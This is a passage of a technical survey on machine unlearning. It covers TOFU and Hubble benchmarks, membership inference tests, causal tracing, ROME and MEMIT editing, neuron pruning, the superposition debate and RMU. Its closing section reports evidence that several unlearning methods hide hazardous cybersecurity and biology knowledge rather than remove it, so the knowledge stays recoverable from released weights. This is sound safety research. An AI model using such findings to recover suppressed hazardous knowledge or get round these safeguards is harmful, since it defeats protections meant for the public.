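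Retraining a language model without the forgotten data takes too much compute because of the scale of training, and a large enough image model would have the same problem. The developer of a language model therefore has no retrained model to compare the result with, unless an experimenter adds the data to be forgotten at a stage of training that takes little compute to repeat.

### TOFU: a reference made from invented authors

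Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models on the data to be forgotten. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. At first, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth dates in the 1970s, with a cluster in 1975, and overused the words "echoes", "shadows" and "tides" in their book titles. A model might guess such answers from its pretraining, so Maini and colleagues chose the birthplaces, birth years, genres and parents' occupations in advance and gave GPT-4 words from real book titles.

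Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on all 200 authors for five epochs raised the overlap between its answers and the true ones from 0.36 to 0.98. The model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. The result is compared with a reference model, made by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on only the remaining authors.

Comparing the two models takes some care, because a text answer can be right in many wordings, and a fine-tuned model favours the wording it was trained on. For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, TOFU therefore uses a reworded true answer $\tilde a$ and a set $A$ of five false answers with the same form. If the true answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, a false one gives her genre as romance. The truth ratio is

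$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} p(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{p(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The exponents turn the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so answers of different lengths can be compared. If the average token has a probability of 0.6 in the true answer and 0.3 in the false ones, $R$ is 0.5. If a model gives true and false answers about the same probability per token, $R$ is around 1.

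The experimenter computes $R$ for every question about the forgotten authors, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference, then applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \sup_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|,$$

where $F_U(x)$ is the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ is the same for the reference. The p-value of this gap is the forget quality. For $n$ questions and a threshold of 0.05, the test detects a difference if $D$ exceeds roughly $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$.

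A model fails at a gap of 0.10 when the request covers 20 authors (400 questions), at 0.30 when it covers two, and at 0.43 when it covers one, so scores for requests of different sizes aren't comparable.

None of Maini and colleagues' four baselines, which included gradient ascent with and without a retain set, reached 0.05 even when the request was to forget two authors. Later methods did, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 on the same request.

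The test correctly finds little difference between models that never saw the authors in question. Three reference models, trained without 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, were hard to tell apart on questions about authors none of them had seen, with p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. However, a model that writes gibberish may assign equally tiny probabilities to true and false answers and so match the reference by accident. TOFU therefore reports model utility next to forget quality. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, from three measures each applied to questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. One low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have a harmonic mean of 0.31 and an ordinary average of 0.81.

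TOFU has become the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, so its simplifications matter. It supplies both the forget set and the retain set. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that in practice somebody first has to find the forget set, and that finding a suitable retain set is just as hard.

TOFU also introduces its facts only in fine-tuning, whereas a real author's biography would have entered the model during pretraining, probably in several wordings. Both differences seem to matter. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts at different points in pretraining. The finished model had not memorised the texts if they appeared only in the first quarter, and more of them could be extracted if they appeared only in the last quarter than if they were spread throughout. TOFU's facts come even later, after pretraining. Given only a person's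 name, an eight-billion-weight model revealed more details of that person's biography if it had trained on many paraphrases than if it had trained on exact copies, at least when there were many repetitions.

### Hubble: a reference for pretrained text

Wei and colleagues also built the comparison that TOFU lacks. They pretrained pairs of language models on the same corpus, but added book passages, biographies and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair, the "perturbed" model. They first removed any documents from the corpus that already contained these texts, then inserted each text a random number of times, from 0 to 256. The insertions make up less than 0.1% of the training data. The largest models have only eight billion weights, but the whole suite still took 200,000 GPU hours, or about four months on their cluster of 64 GPUs.

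The unlearning test used the largest perturbed model and the texts that appeared 256 times in its training data. Half of these texts were the forget set, and the other half were similar texts that the model should remember, such as biographies of other people in the same format. Unlearning succeeded if the resulting model scored like the standard model on the forget set and like the original perturbed model on everything else.

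Wei and colleagues ran three methods designed for language models, RMU, Representation Rerouting and SatImp, each with a search over its settings. None reached the target, though SatImp came closest. All three moved the model towards the standard one on the forget set, but they also made it worse on the neighbouring texts. The retain set, Wikitext, contained nothing like the biographies, so they also tried using the neighbouring texts as the retain set. The overall pattern stayed the same, and RMU and Representation Rerouting did worse.

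This is better evidence than TOFU's about pretrained text, though it concerns text the model had seen 256 times. Maini and colleagues expect most legal requests to come from private people who appear in very few documents. For a biography that Wei and colleagues inserted once, the best membership inference attack scored 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 256 copies, most attacks scored 1. So for the people most likely to request removal, the model may have retained little to remove, or the available tests may be too weak to detect what it retained, and I don't think anyone can tell which from these numbers.

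### A reference that the algorithm cannot reach

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that local algorithms, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, can't be relied on to match the retrained reference model, even when someone has trained one. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss are examples of local algorithms. The argument assumes that the algorithm doesn't know the order in which the model learned its data, and that training had several stages with different data, as it does for language models.

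They prove the result for linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and the other on B and then on A. Each stage has a penalty for moving far from the weights of the previous stage, so the two models end up with different weights. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent on the squared error. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference between their weights at the start, then after $t$ steps it is

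$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}X_F^\top X_F,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the rows of $X_F$ are the $k$ forgotten inputs. Any part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set grows exponentially. The rest stays as it was.

With a single weight, an input of 1 and a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies the difference between two models by 1.1. Models that start 0.1 apart are almost 12 apart after 50 steps. The difference between their predictions on new test inputs grows at the same rate. Suppose the retrained reference is a fixed model, and success means an average squared distance of at most $\varepsilon$ from it. If both unlearned models succeeded, the average squared distance between them would be at most $4\varepsilon$, so if it is larger, at least one has failed.

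The algorithm would still fail if each training order had its own reference, because the two references would stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models kept separating. A more serious limitation is that the proof hardly depends on training order. It only requires two models that differ in the relevant directions, which different random starting weights could also produce, because gradient ascent amplifies any such difference. The theorem also applies only after enough steps, and careful practitioners stop gradient ascent early.

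Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's fictional authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They varied the position of the refusal stage and then made every model unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. Models trained in different orders diverged within a few steps, sometimes even when their predictions had been nearly identical before unlearning. For the largest model of each family, the effect on arithmetic accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the order of training. The order also affected whether unlearning one wording of an answer weakened another. They did not measure which order came closest to a retrained model, because they were studying the divergence itself.

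In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. With NPO on the eight-billion-weight Llama, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 2.2 to 3.4 when the refusal stage came earlier, but by only 0.7 when it came last. TOFU's facts are also newly learned when unlearning begins, so gradient ascent might work faster on older knowledge. The comparison is imperfect, because TOFU's forgotten and retained authors are learned in the same fine-tuning stage.

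The result doesn't cover SCRUB, SalUn or NPO with a retain loss, because they also train on retained data. Yu and colleagues expect such methods to need more retained data as the training distribution gets more complex. The theorem doesn't refer to language, and the pre-trained Swin-T image network was also trained in stages. But a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on shuffled CIFAR-10 has no such stages, so classifier experiments rarely run into the problem.

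### How carefully did anyone measure forgetting in classifiers?

References that take little compute to produce don't help much if the comparison is crude. The usual membership inference attack applies one rule to all pictures, such as that the network probably trained on any picture it classifies with high confidence. Hayes and colleagues call this a population attack and compare it with an attack fitted to each example. In the fitted attack, the attacker collects outputs for a given picture from many models that unlearned it and many that were never trained on it, then checks which group the model under attack resembles.

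For example, networks that never saw a particular blurry photograph of a cat might give "cat" a probability of about 30%, while networks that unlearned it give 60% (the numbers are invented). A test that applies the same 90% cutoff to every picture would classify this one as unseen in both cases, so the unlearning would appear to have worked. An attacker who knows that 30% is normal for this photograph can see that 60% is too high.

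The fitted attack was much stronger, both on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and on the language model PaLM 2. Under this attack, many unlearning methods gave less privacy protection than they had appeared to, or none. Some forgotten examples became safer while others became more exposed. Two leading methods, one of them by Kurmanji and colleagues, also increased the leakage for over half of the training examples that nobody had asked to remove.

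Part of the problem is that networks unlearn different examples at different speeds, so any single stopping point comes too early for some and too late for others. SCRUB's rewind picks one stopping point for the whole forget set. Hayes and colleagues tried a simple way of choosing a stopping point for each example, but it did not improve privacy.

The choice of forget set can also hide the problem. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) observes that a small random sample of the training data probably consists mostly of examples that were never at much risk. Attacks on such a sample do badly however well the unlearning method worked. Many CIFAR-10 tests use a sample of this kind, made up of 100 random pictures.

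The organisers of the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, held in late 2023, tried to set a higher standard. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and its results. In the task, a network estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people ask for their data to be deleted. Each algorithm had to finish in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take. The competition attracted 1,121 teams.

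For scoring, the organisers trained many original and many retrained networks and ran each algorithm on all the originals. For every forgotten face, they compared the unlearned networks' confidence in the right answer with the retrained networks', and searched for the cutoffs that best separated the two groups. From the error rates of the best attack they estimated $\varepsilon$, the quantity in the differential-privacy definition of unlearning:

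$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\; \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}.$$

FPR and FNR are the attacker's false positive and false negative rates. When $\delta$ is near zero, $\hat\varepsilon$ is 0 if both rates are 50% and 2.2 if both are 10%. The organisers combined these estimates over all the forgotten faces, then lowered the score of any algorithm that left the network less accurate than a retrained one.

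By this measure the best entries beat the existing algorithms, which is decent evidence of progress on classifiers. Triantafillou and colleagues also found that two algorithms with similar overall values of $\varepsilon$ could behave very differently on individual faces, in line with what Hayes and colleagues saw. The ranking of the leading methods stayed stable under several variations of the evaluation, so a version that uses less compute may be good enough to choose between algorithms. Even that version needs a collection of retrained models, which most developers can't afford to produce when the fact to be forgotten was learned in pretraining.

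## Where a language model stores a fact

SSD and SalUn can work only if some weights matter much more for the forget set than for everything else. If the forgotten and the retained knowledge depend on the same weights, even a complete forget set and a retrained reference won't help. SSD's results on Zephyr-7B suggested that few weights in language models are strongly specialised, but SSD looks for such weights only by comparing gradients on two datasets. Other researchers have tried to find individual facts inside a model.

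### Tracing one fact

A language model should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced facts like this one through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

On the first run, the experimenter saves the model's internal state at every layer and token. On the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run repeats the noisy one but puts back a single saved state, from one layer and one token. The indirect effect of that state is

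$$\mathrm{IE} = p_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - p_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Suppose the noise lowers the probability from 80% to 5%, and restoring one state raises it to 45%. The effect of that state is then 40 percentage points.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the feed-forward outputs of several consecutive layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers around the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports the same measurement on other models, using the same 1,000 prompts. The large effects were again concentrated in consecutive layers.

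Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give a fuller account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. When a model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", the feed-forward parts of its early layers add many attributes of the Space Needle to the internal state at the last token of the name, whether or not the prompt asks about them. Meanwhile, attention carries the relation ("is in downtown") to the last token of the prompt. In later layers, attention picks out the attribute that fits the relation and copies it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces "Seattle". A developer could therefore interrupt recall by stopping the model from retrieving the attribute or by stopping it from copying the attribute to the end of the prompt, but the second method would leave the attribute in the internal state.

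### Rewriting the fact with ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues used their result to change facts. The feed-forward part of a layer has two matrices. The first produces the activations of several thousand neurons, which form a list $k$. The second, $W$, turns these activations into the update $v = Wk$ that the layer adds to the token's state. ROME (rank-one model editing) treats $k$ as a key that stands for the subject and $v$ as the stored value. To make the model answer "Paris", it searches for a value $v^*$ that produces this answer, then changes $W$ to

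$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k},$$

where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$.

The edit changes the output for any other key $k'$ in proportion to $k^\top C^{-1}k'$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, a key at right angles to $k$ gets none of the change and a key at 60 degrees gets half of it. So ROME needs the Space Needle to have a pattern of activations that differs from those of other subjects, but not a neuron of its own. This is a weaker requirement than SSD's.

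MEMIT, a later method from Meng and colleagues, edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several consecutive layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it used six layers. The first layer makes a sixth of the required change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on, so that no single matrix changes much. Spreading the change is meant to limit damage, and it isn't evidence that the model had stored each fact in six equal parts.

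### Why tracing doesn't identify the best layer to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing effects can help choose which layer to edit. They edited facts at different layers and compared how well each edit worked with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer. The tracing effect was almost useless as a predictor. Most of the variation in edit success depended on which layer they edited, and adding the tracing results barely improved the prediction. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing gave no sign that the model stored the fact.

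This is partly because causal tracing measures whether the state at a given layer contains the information. If layer 5 adds "Seattle" to the state, restoring the state after layer 6 or 7 also brings back the answer, even if those layers only pass it along. An edit needs a layer where changing the weights can override the answer, and that layer may normally contribute little to the fact.

Two papers look more favourable to tracing. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) is about removing people's identities from models that process both pictures and text. Restricting NPO to the feed-forward layers with the largest tracing effects improved both forgetting and retention. With an added signal to preserve other knowledge, the score for correct answers about the forgotten people fell from 50 to 36, with only modest losses elsewhere. Training layers from the middle of the ranking caused too little forgetting.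 Training random or bottom-ranked layers caused more, but only because the model also lost what it should have kept. Attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but training them hardly reduced the score. *KUDA* (2026) reports a similar contrast in language models, where layers with a large feed-forward effect were much better targets than layers with a large attention effect.

These results don't contradict Hase and colleagues, who also found that the choice of layer matters. They doubted that tracing each fact works better than choosing the same layer for every fact. The newer experiments compare groups of layers that rank high or low on average, so a developer who always trained the same run of feed-forward layers might do just as well without tracing. The attention results directly support Hase and colleagues' warning, since a large tracing effect turned out to be a bad reason to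 train attention layers.

Controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) indicate that no single set of weights has to change for unlearning to succeed, which undermines the assumption behind localised methods. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that researchers usually don't know which weights encode a fact. If they use one localisation method to identify those weights, they can measure only how far other methods agree with it. The LACUNA testbed avoids this circularity by choosing which weights will store new knowledge before the model trains on it. However, knowledge that training has confined to chosen weights may be easier to find than knowledge a model has picked up from ordinary text.

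### Removing neurons

Selective pruning is close to SSD in spirit, but it removes whole neurons and needs no gradients. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, scored each neuron $n$ by

$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(F,n)}{I(R,n)+\epsilon}, \qquad I(A,n) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}|z_n(x)|,$$

where $z_n(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$ and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. They set the top-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons to zero, recalculated the scores and repeated this, because other parts of a network sometimes take over from the part that was removed.

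Pruning neurons from OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, cut the accuracy of its next-token predictions by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. By the time pruning had cut accuracy on code by about 80%, accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. General accuracy therefore fell by 1 point for every 7 points lost on code in the first stage, and by 1 for every 3 in the second. Pruning removes the most specialised neurons first, so each later step has to remove neurons that the model also uses for other text.

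This is far more selective than SSD was on WMDP, where it removed a larger share of general knowledge than of hazardous biology. But code has its own symbols and layout, whereas papers on hazardous biology share their vocabulary and much of their content with harmless ones. Pochinkov and Schoots found that similarity matters, as Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. In a Vision Transformer, they easily separated the bird classes of ImageNet, a large image dataset, from the other classes. A whole programming skill is roughly equivalent to a group of image classes, so neither result is much evidence about a single fact.

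In most models, how selectively the researchers could remove an ability depended on whether they pruned feed-forward or attention neurons. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the drops in accuracy on code and on general text was 59.6 points with feed-forward neurons and 28.4 with attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Pythia was the hardest to prune selectively, although it was the only language model trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The researchers had expected models trained with dropout to be harder to prune selectively because their abilities would be spread more widely.

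### Choosing which weights and layers to train

Other methods keep gradient-based unlearning but freeze part of the model. WAGLE, by Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), scores each weight by how much removing it would raise the loss on the forget set, and adjusts the score for the weight's importance to retained data. It then trains only the selected weights. This improved unlearning with several loss functions, including NPO, on the TOFU and WMDP benchmarks. *SIMU* (2025) nevertheless says that few studies have explored whether localisation transfers to text generators, because most earlier work used models like BERT, which fill in missing words.

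A method described as "targeted" in this literature may still change most of a model's layers. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) ranks layers by the number of important weights they contain, then trains 75% of them. It is useful to know which quarter can be left alone, but if the other three quarters have to change, the method has hardly located the knowledge.

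*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) starts by training fewer layers. Applying SSD's idea to layers, it divides the size of each layer's gradient on the forget set by its size on the retain set, then trains the layers with the highest ratios. If this doesn't remove enough, it adds the next layer in the ranking and continues until the model meets a stopping criterion. It computes the ranking only once, at the start, so it can't account for changes in which layers matter during training.

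The number of layers an unlearning method has to change probably depends on what the model has to forget. ROME can change a fact by editing one layer, but toxicity is a tendency that appears across many different sentences. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), training one or two layers of Llama-3.1-8B left it about as toxic as before, while training groups of three or more reduced toxicity further on average. Results varied widely among groups with the same number of layers, and several of the best groups included middle and later layers.

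Adaptive localisation goes further by learning which weights to change. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, considered deletion requests that arrive one after another. Their method, ALKN, first trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, which gives weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and then moves the model the opposite way:

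$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta).$$

If the extra training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and $\lambda$ is 1, the new weight is 0.46. A learned mask restricts the extra training to some of the weights and favors different weights for different requests. ALKN also lowers the learning rate for weights that were important for earlier requests. It also adjusts for knowledge that an earlier request has already weakened, because the model's knowledge of TOFU authors declined before any request to forget them.

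Wuerkaixi and colleagues report that ALKN kept over 95% of the model's general performance after sufficient unlearning, while some of the methods they compared it with kept none. ALKN combines localisation with other changes, including a gentler training loss, so localisation may account for only part of this result.

### Aiming at the lookup

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, chose which parts of the model to edit based on their role in recalling a fact. Causal tracing and its faster variants rank parts of the network by their effect on the output, so they may pick the attention heads and later layers that copy the attribute to the end of the prompt. Disabling those parts stops the model from giving its usual answer but leaves the attribute in its internal state, where a differently worded question or another part of the network might still retrieve it.

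They looked for the earlier stage instead. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sport from the model's internal state after each layer. If a probe succeeds after a certain layer but not before it, the model has probably retrieved the fact there. They then restricted unlearning to the feed-forward layers at that stage. Compared with edits at the places found by output tracing, these edits remained more effective when the question format changed and were harder to reverse through relearning.

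This suggests that localisation can help, but only when it is based on an account of how the model recalls facts. The researchers had to identify the lookup layers for sports facts by hand, and nobody has done the same for everything a model knows about a private person.

### Model editing as a method of unlearning

An editing method can make a model "forget" a fact by changing its answer to a refusal. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five editing methods with four standard unlearning methods. One test used 40 real-world facts learned in pretraining, and the other used 20 facts from invented contracts learned in fine-tuning. The table shows the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the true ones. Before unlearning, it was 0.82 for the real facts and 1.00 for the contracts.

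| Method | Real facts to forget | Real facts to keep | Contract facts to forget | Contract facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

ROME and MEMIT ruined the model. Overlap between keys that is harmless in one edit can add up over dozens of edits. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, restricts each change to directions that should not affect other knowledge. On the real facts, it had the best balance of any method in the comparison without using a retain set, but on the contracts the model lost three quarters of what it should have kept. The contract facts all have the same form, so their keys may be too similar for AlphaEdit to separate,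 although the same similarity did less harm to gradient ascent.

The ranking also changes with the model. On Mistral-7B, gradient ascent with a retain set removed the real facts completely (0.00) and kept an overlap of 0.52 on the others. AlphaEdit scored 0.26 on the real facts and 0.66 on the others, while WISE fell to 0.05 and 0.13. Whatever its scores, WISE is the least convincing as deletion, because it stores its edits in a side memory and leaves the original weights unchanged.

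ROME and MEMIT did much better when Li, Wang and colleagues joined several questions into one and made a single edit for the group. They could do this because every question to be forgotten can have the same answer, "I don't know". Both methods then outperformed all the unlearning baselines, which suggests that the number of successive edits had caused much of the damage.

### Do neurons have one job?

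Whether removing neurons can delete a fact depends on what else those neurons do. Early studies of image and language models found many "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

A two-neuron example shows why this is bad for selective deletion. Suppose a network represents three concepts by the activations A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Deleting the first neuron removes A and leaves B and C distinguishable. Deleting the second neuron to remove B turns both B and C into (−0.5, 0), so the network can no longer tell them apart. B and C may be unrelated, so the developer couldn't have predicted the damage from their meanings. Under superposition, the developer should target directions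 in activation space, as ROME does, instead of single neurons. Even then, removing the direction of B shortens C, because the two aren't at right angles.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the early evidence for superposition. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the paper calls each sign a "pole". A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that grew from one meaning into related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

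Some of the increase since earlier audits in the share of neurons judged interpretable comes from better tools and looser comparisons. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI judged 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, while the new estimate, from a random sample of 500 of them, is about 70%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Zvi Mowshowitz cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata also accepts that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

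Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they have found everything. This second objection is more serious for unlearning, because a deletion would damage the functions that researchers had missed.

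The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the weaker claim that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either one role or one that matters far more than the others, but that some are genuinely polysemantic. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Different neurons matter for different tokens, so this doesn't mean that anyone could delete 92% of the network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

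If Cammarata is right, selective deletion is more predictable but not necessarily more precise. A network with limited capacity may use one neuron for many kinds of car, so removing it to forget one kind would affect the others. The damage would mostly be limited to related subjects, whereas under superposition it would spread to unrelated ones. Existing unlearning methods often damage related knowledge, such as biographies in the same format, but they change weights throughout the network, so this is weak evidence about what individual neurons store.

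A neuron can have a clear function and still be used for unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a question about who wrote one of the Gospels. Removing it to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools would also affect an answer about the Bible. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. So it may be possible to identify neurons that represent each part of a fact without finding any neuron used only for that fact.

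### Why image classes are easier to find

In the last layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, the raw score for "rocket" depends on 512 weights and one constant that no other label uses. Making that constant a large negative number reduces accuracy on rockets to zero and leaves the ranking of the other 99 labels unchanged. This edit targets the label exactly, but the earlier layers would still compute whatever features distinguished rockets. High scores in class forgetting are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can find knowledge inside a network.

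The layers below are less clearly organized. Later layers of a classifier generally respond to more specific things than early ones, which detect edges and simple textures. But in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last hidden layer. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements, with the same data and model size. Mixed neurons also occur in InceptionV1's early layers, and they were a problem in vision before anyone studied them in large language models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the mixed neurons in those early layers into cleaner features.

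Classifiers seem to store individual memorised pictures differently from whole classes. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) studied unusual training pictures that a classifier gets right only because it has memorised them. The layers that mattered for these pictures were generally not the last ones, and about five neurons or channels, scattered over the network, could often account for the memorisation of one picture. A private person's address that occurs in a single document is more like such a picture than like the rocket class, so it might be easier to locate than a famous fact learned from thousands of sentences.

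## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or suppresses it

After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B did little better than guessing on WMDP's biology questions. RMU may have removed the knowledge from the weights, or it may have suppressed it, leaving it in the weights but keeping it out of the answers. The difference matters most to developers who publish a model's weights, because anyone can then modify them and could recover suppressed knowledge. If the aim is to remove data, suppression is a failure regardless of how the model answers.

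### How RMU works

Most of the methods described so far train the model's outputs, whereas representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains its internal state partway through the layers. Li and colleagues designed RMU to perturb that state on hazardous text and preserve it on harmless text.

Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the internal state at token $t$ after one chosen layer, and $h_{\theta_o}(t)$ the same state in a frozen copy of the original model. Before training, the developer draws a random direction $u$ of length 1 and picks a size $c$. Both then stay fixed. The loss is

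$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\theta_o}(t)\rVert^2\right],$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in text $x$. The first term moves the state at every token of a hazardous text towards the same point, $c\,u$. The second keeps the state on harmless text where it was.

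Suppose the state has only two numbers and is (3, 1) on a hazardous token. With $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, the target is (6, 8), and the squared distance to it is 9 + 49 = 58. If the same update moves the state on a harmless token from (3, 1) to (3.2, 1), the squared distance is only 0.04, but multiplying it by an $\alpha$ of 1,000 gives a penalty of 40. The model therefore has to learn to distinguish hazardous text from harmless text. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a fixed target, so its loss can't diverge.

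Training normally changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, so 29 of Zephyr's 32 layers stay unchanged. If Zephyr recalls facts roughly as causal tracing suggested GPT-2 XL does, many of the feed-forward layers that retrieve its biology knowledge are among those 29, which alone makes complete removal unlikely.

Li and colleagues nevertheless reported in 2024 that neither adversarial attacks nor linear probes could recover the unlearned knowledge. But a failed probe rules out only one way of reading knowledge from the model's internal state. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note based on a few days' work, argues that RMU works mostly by flooding that state with "junk" in hazardous contexts. Clearing the junk mostly made the model coherent again, but some knowledge stayed inaccessible, so the note attributes RMU's effect to both a shallow mechanism and a deeper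 one.

This would explain why the unlearned model in Ling and colleagues' experiment failed to answer a harmless question about chlorophyll when the question followed a preface about biosecurity. The preface alone triggered the junk, which spoiled whatever came after it.

### What remained in 23 unlearned models

The most detailed evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

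The usual WMDP test compares answer letters, but Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. Infobae and the Chinese portal 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) report the result. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Some of the 23 scored close to chance when tested on letters. A model can evidently retain an answer after it loses the ability to match that answer to a letter.

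This ranking is suggestive but not conclusive. A model with no knowledge of hacking would rank the correct answer first on about a quarter of the questions by chance, and on more if correct answers tend to sound more plausible than false ones. Without a retrained reference model, nobody knows how much more. The evidence from inside the models is stronger and shows two ways unlearning can hide an answer.

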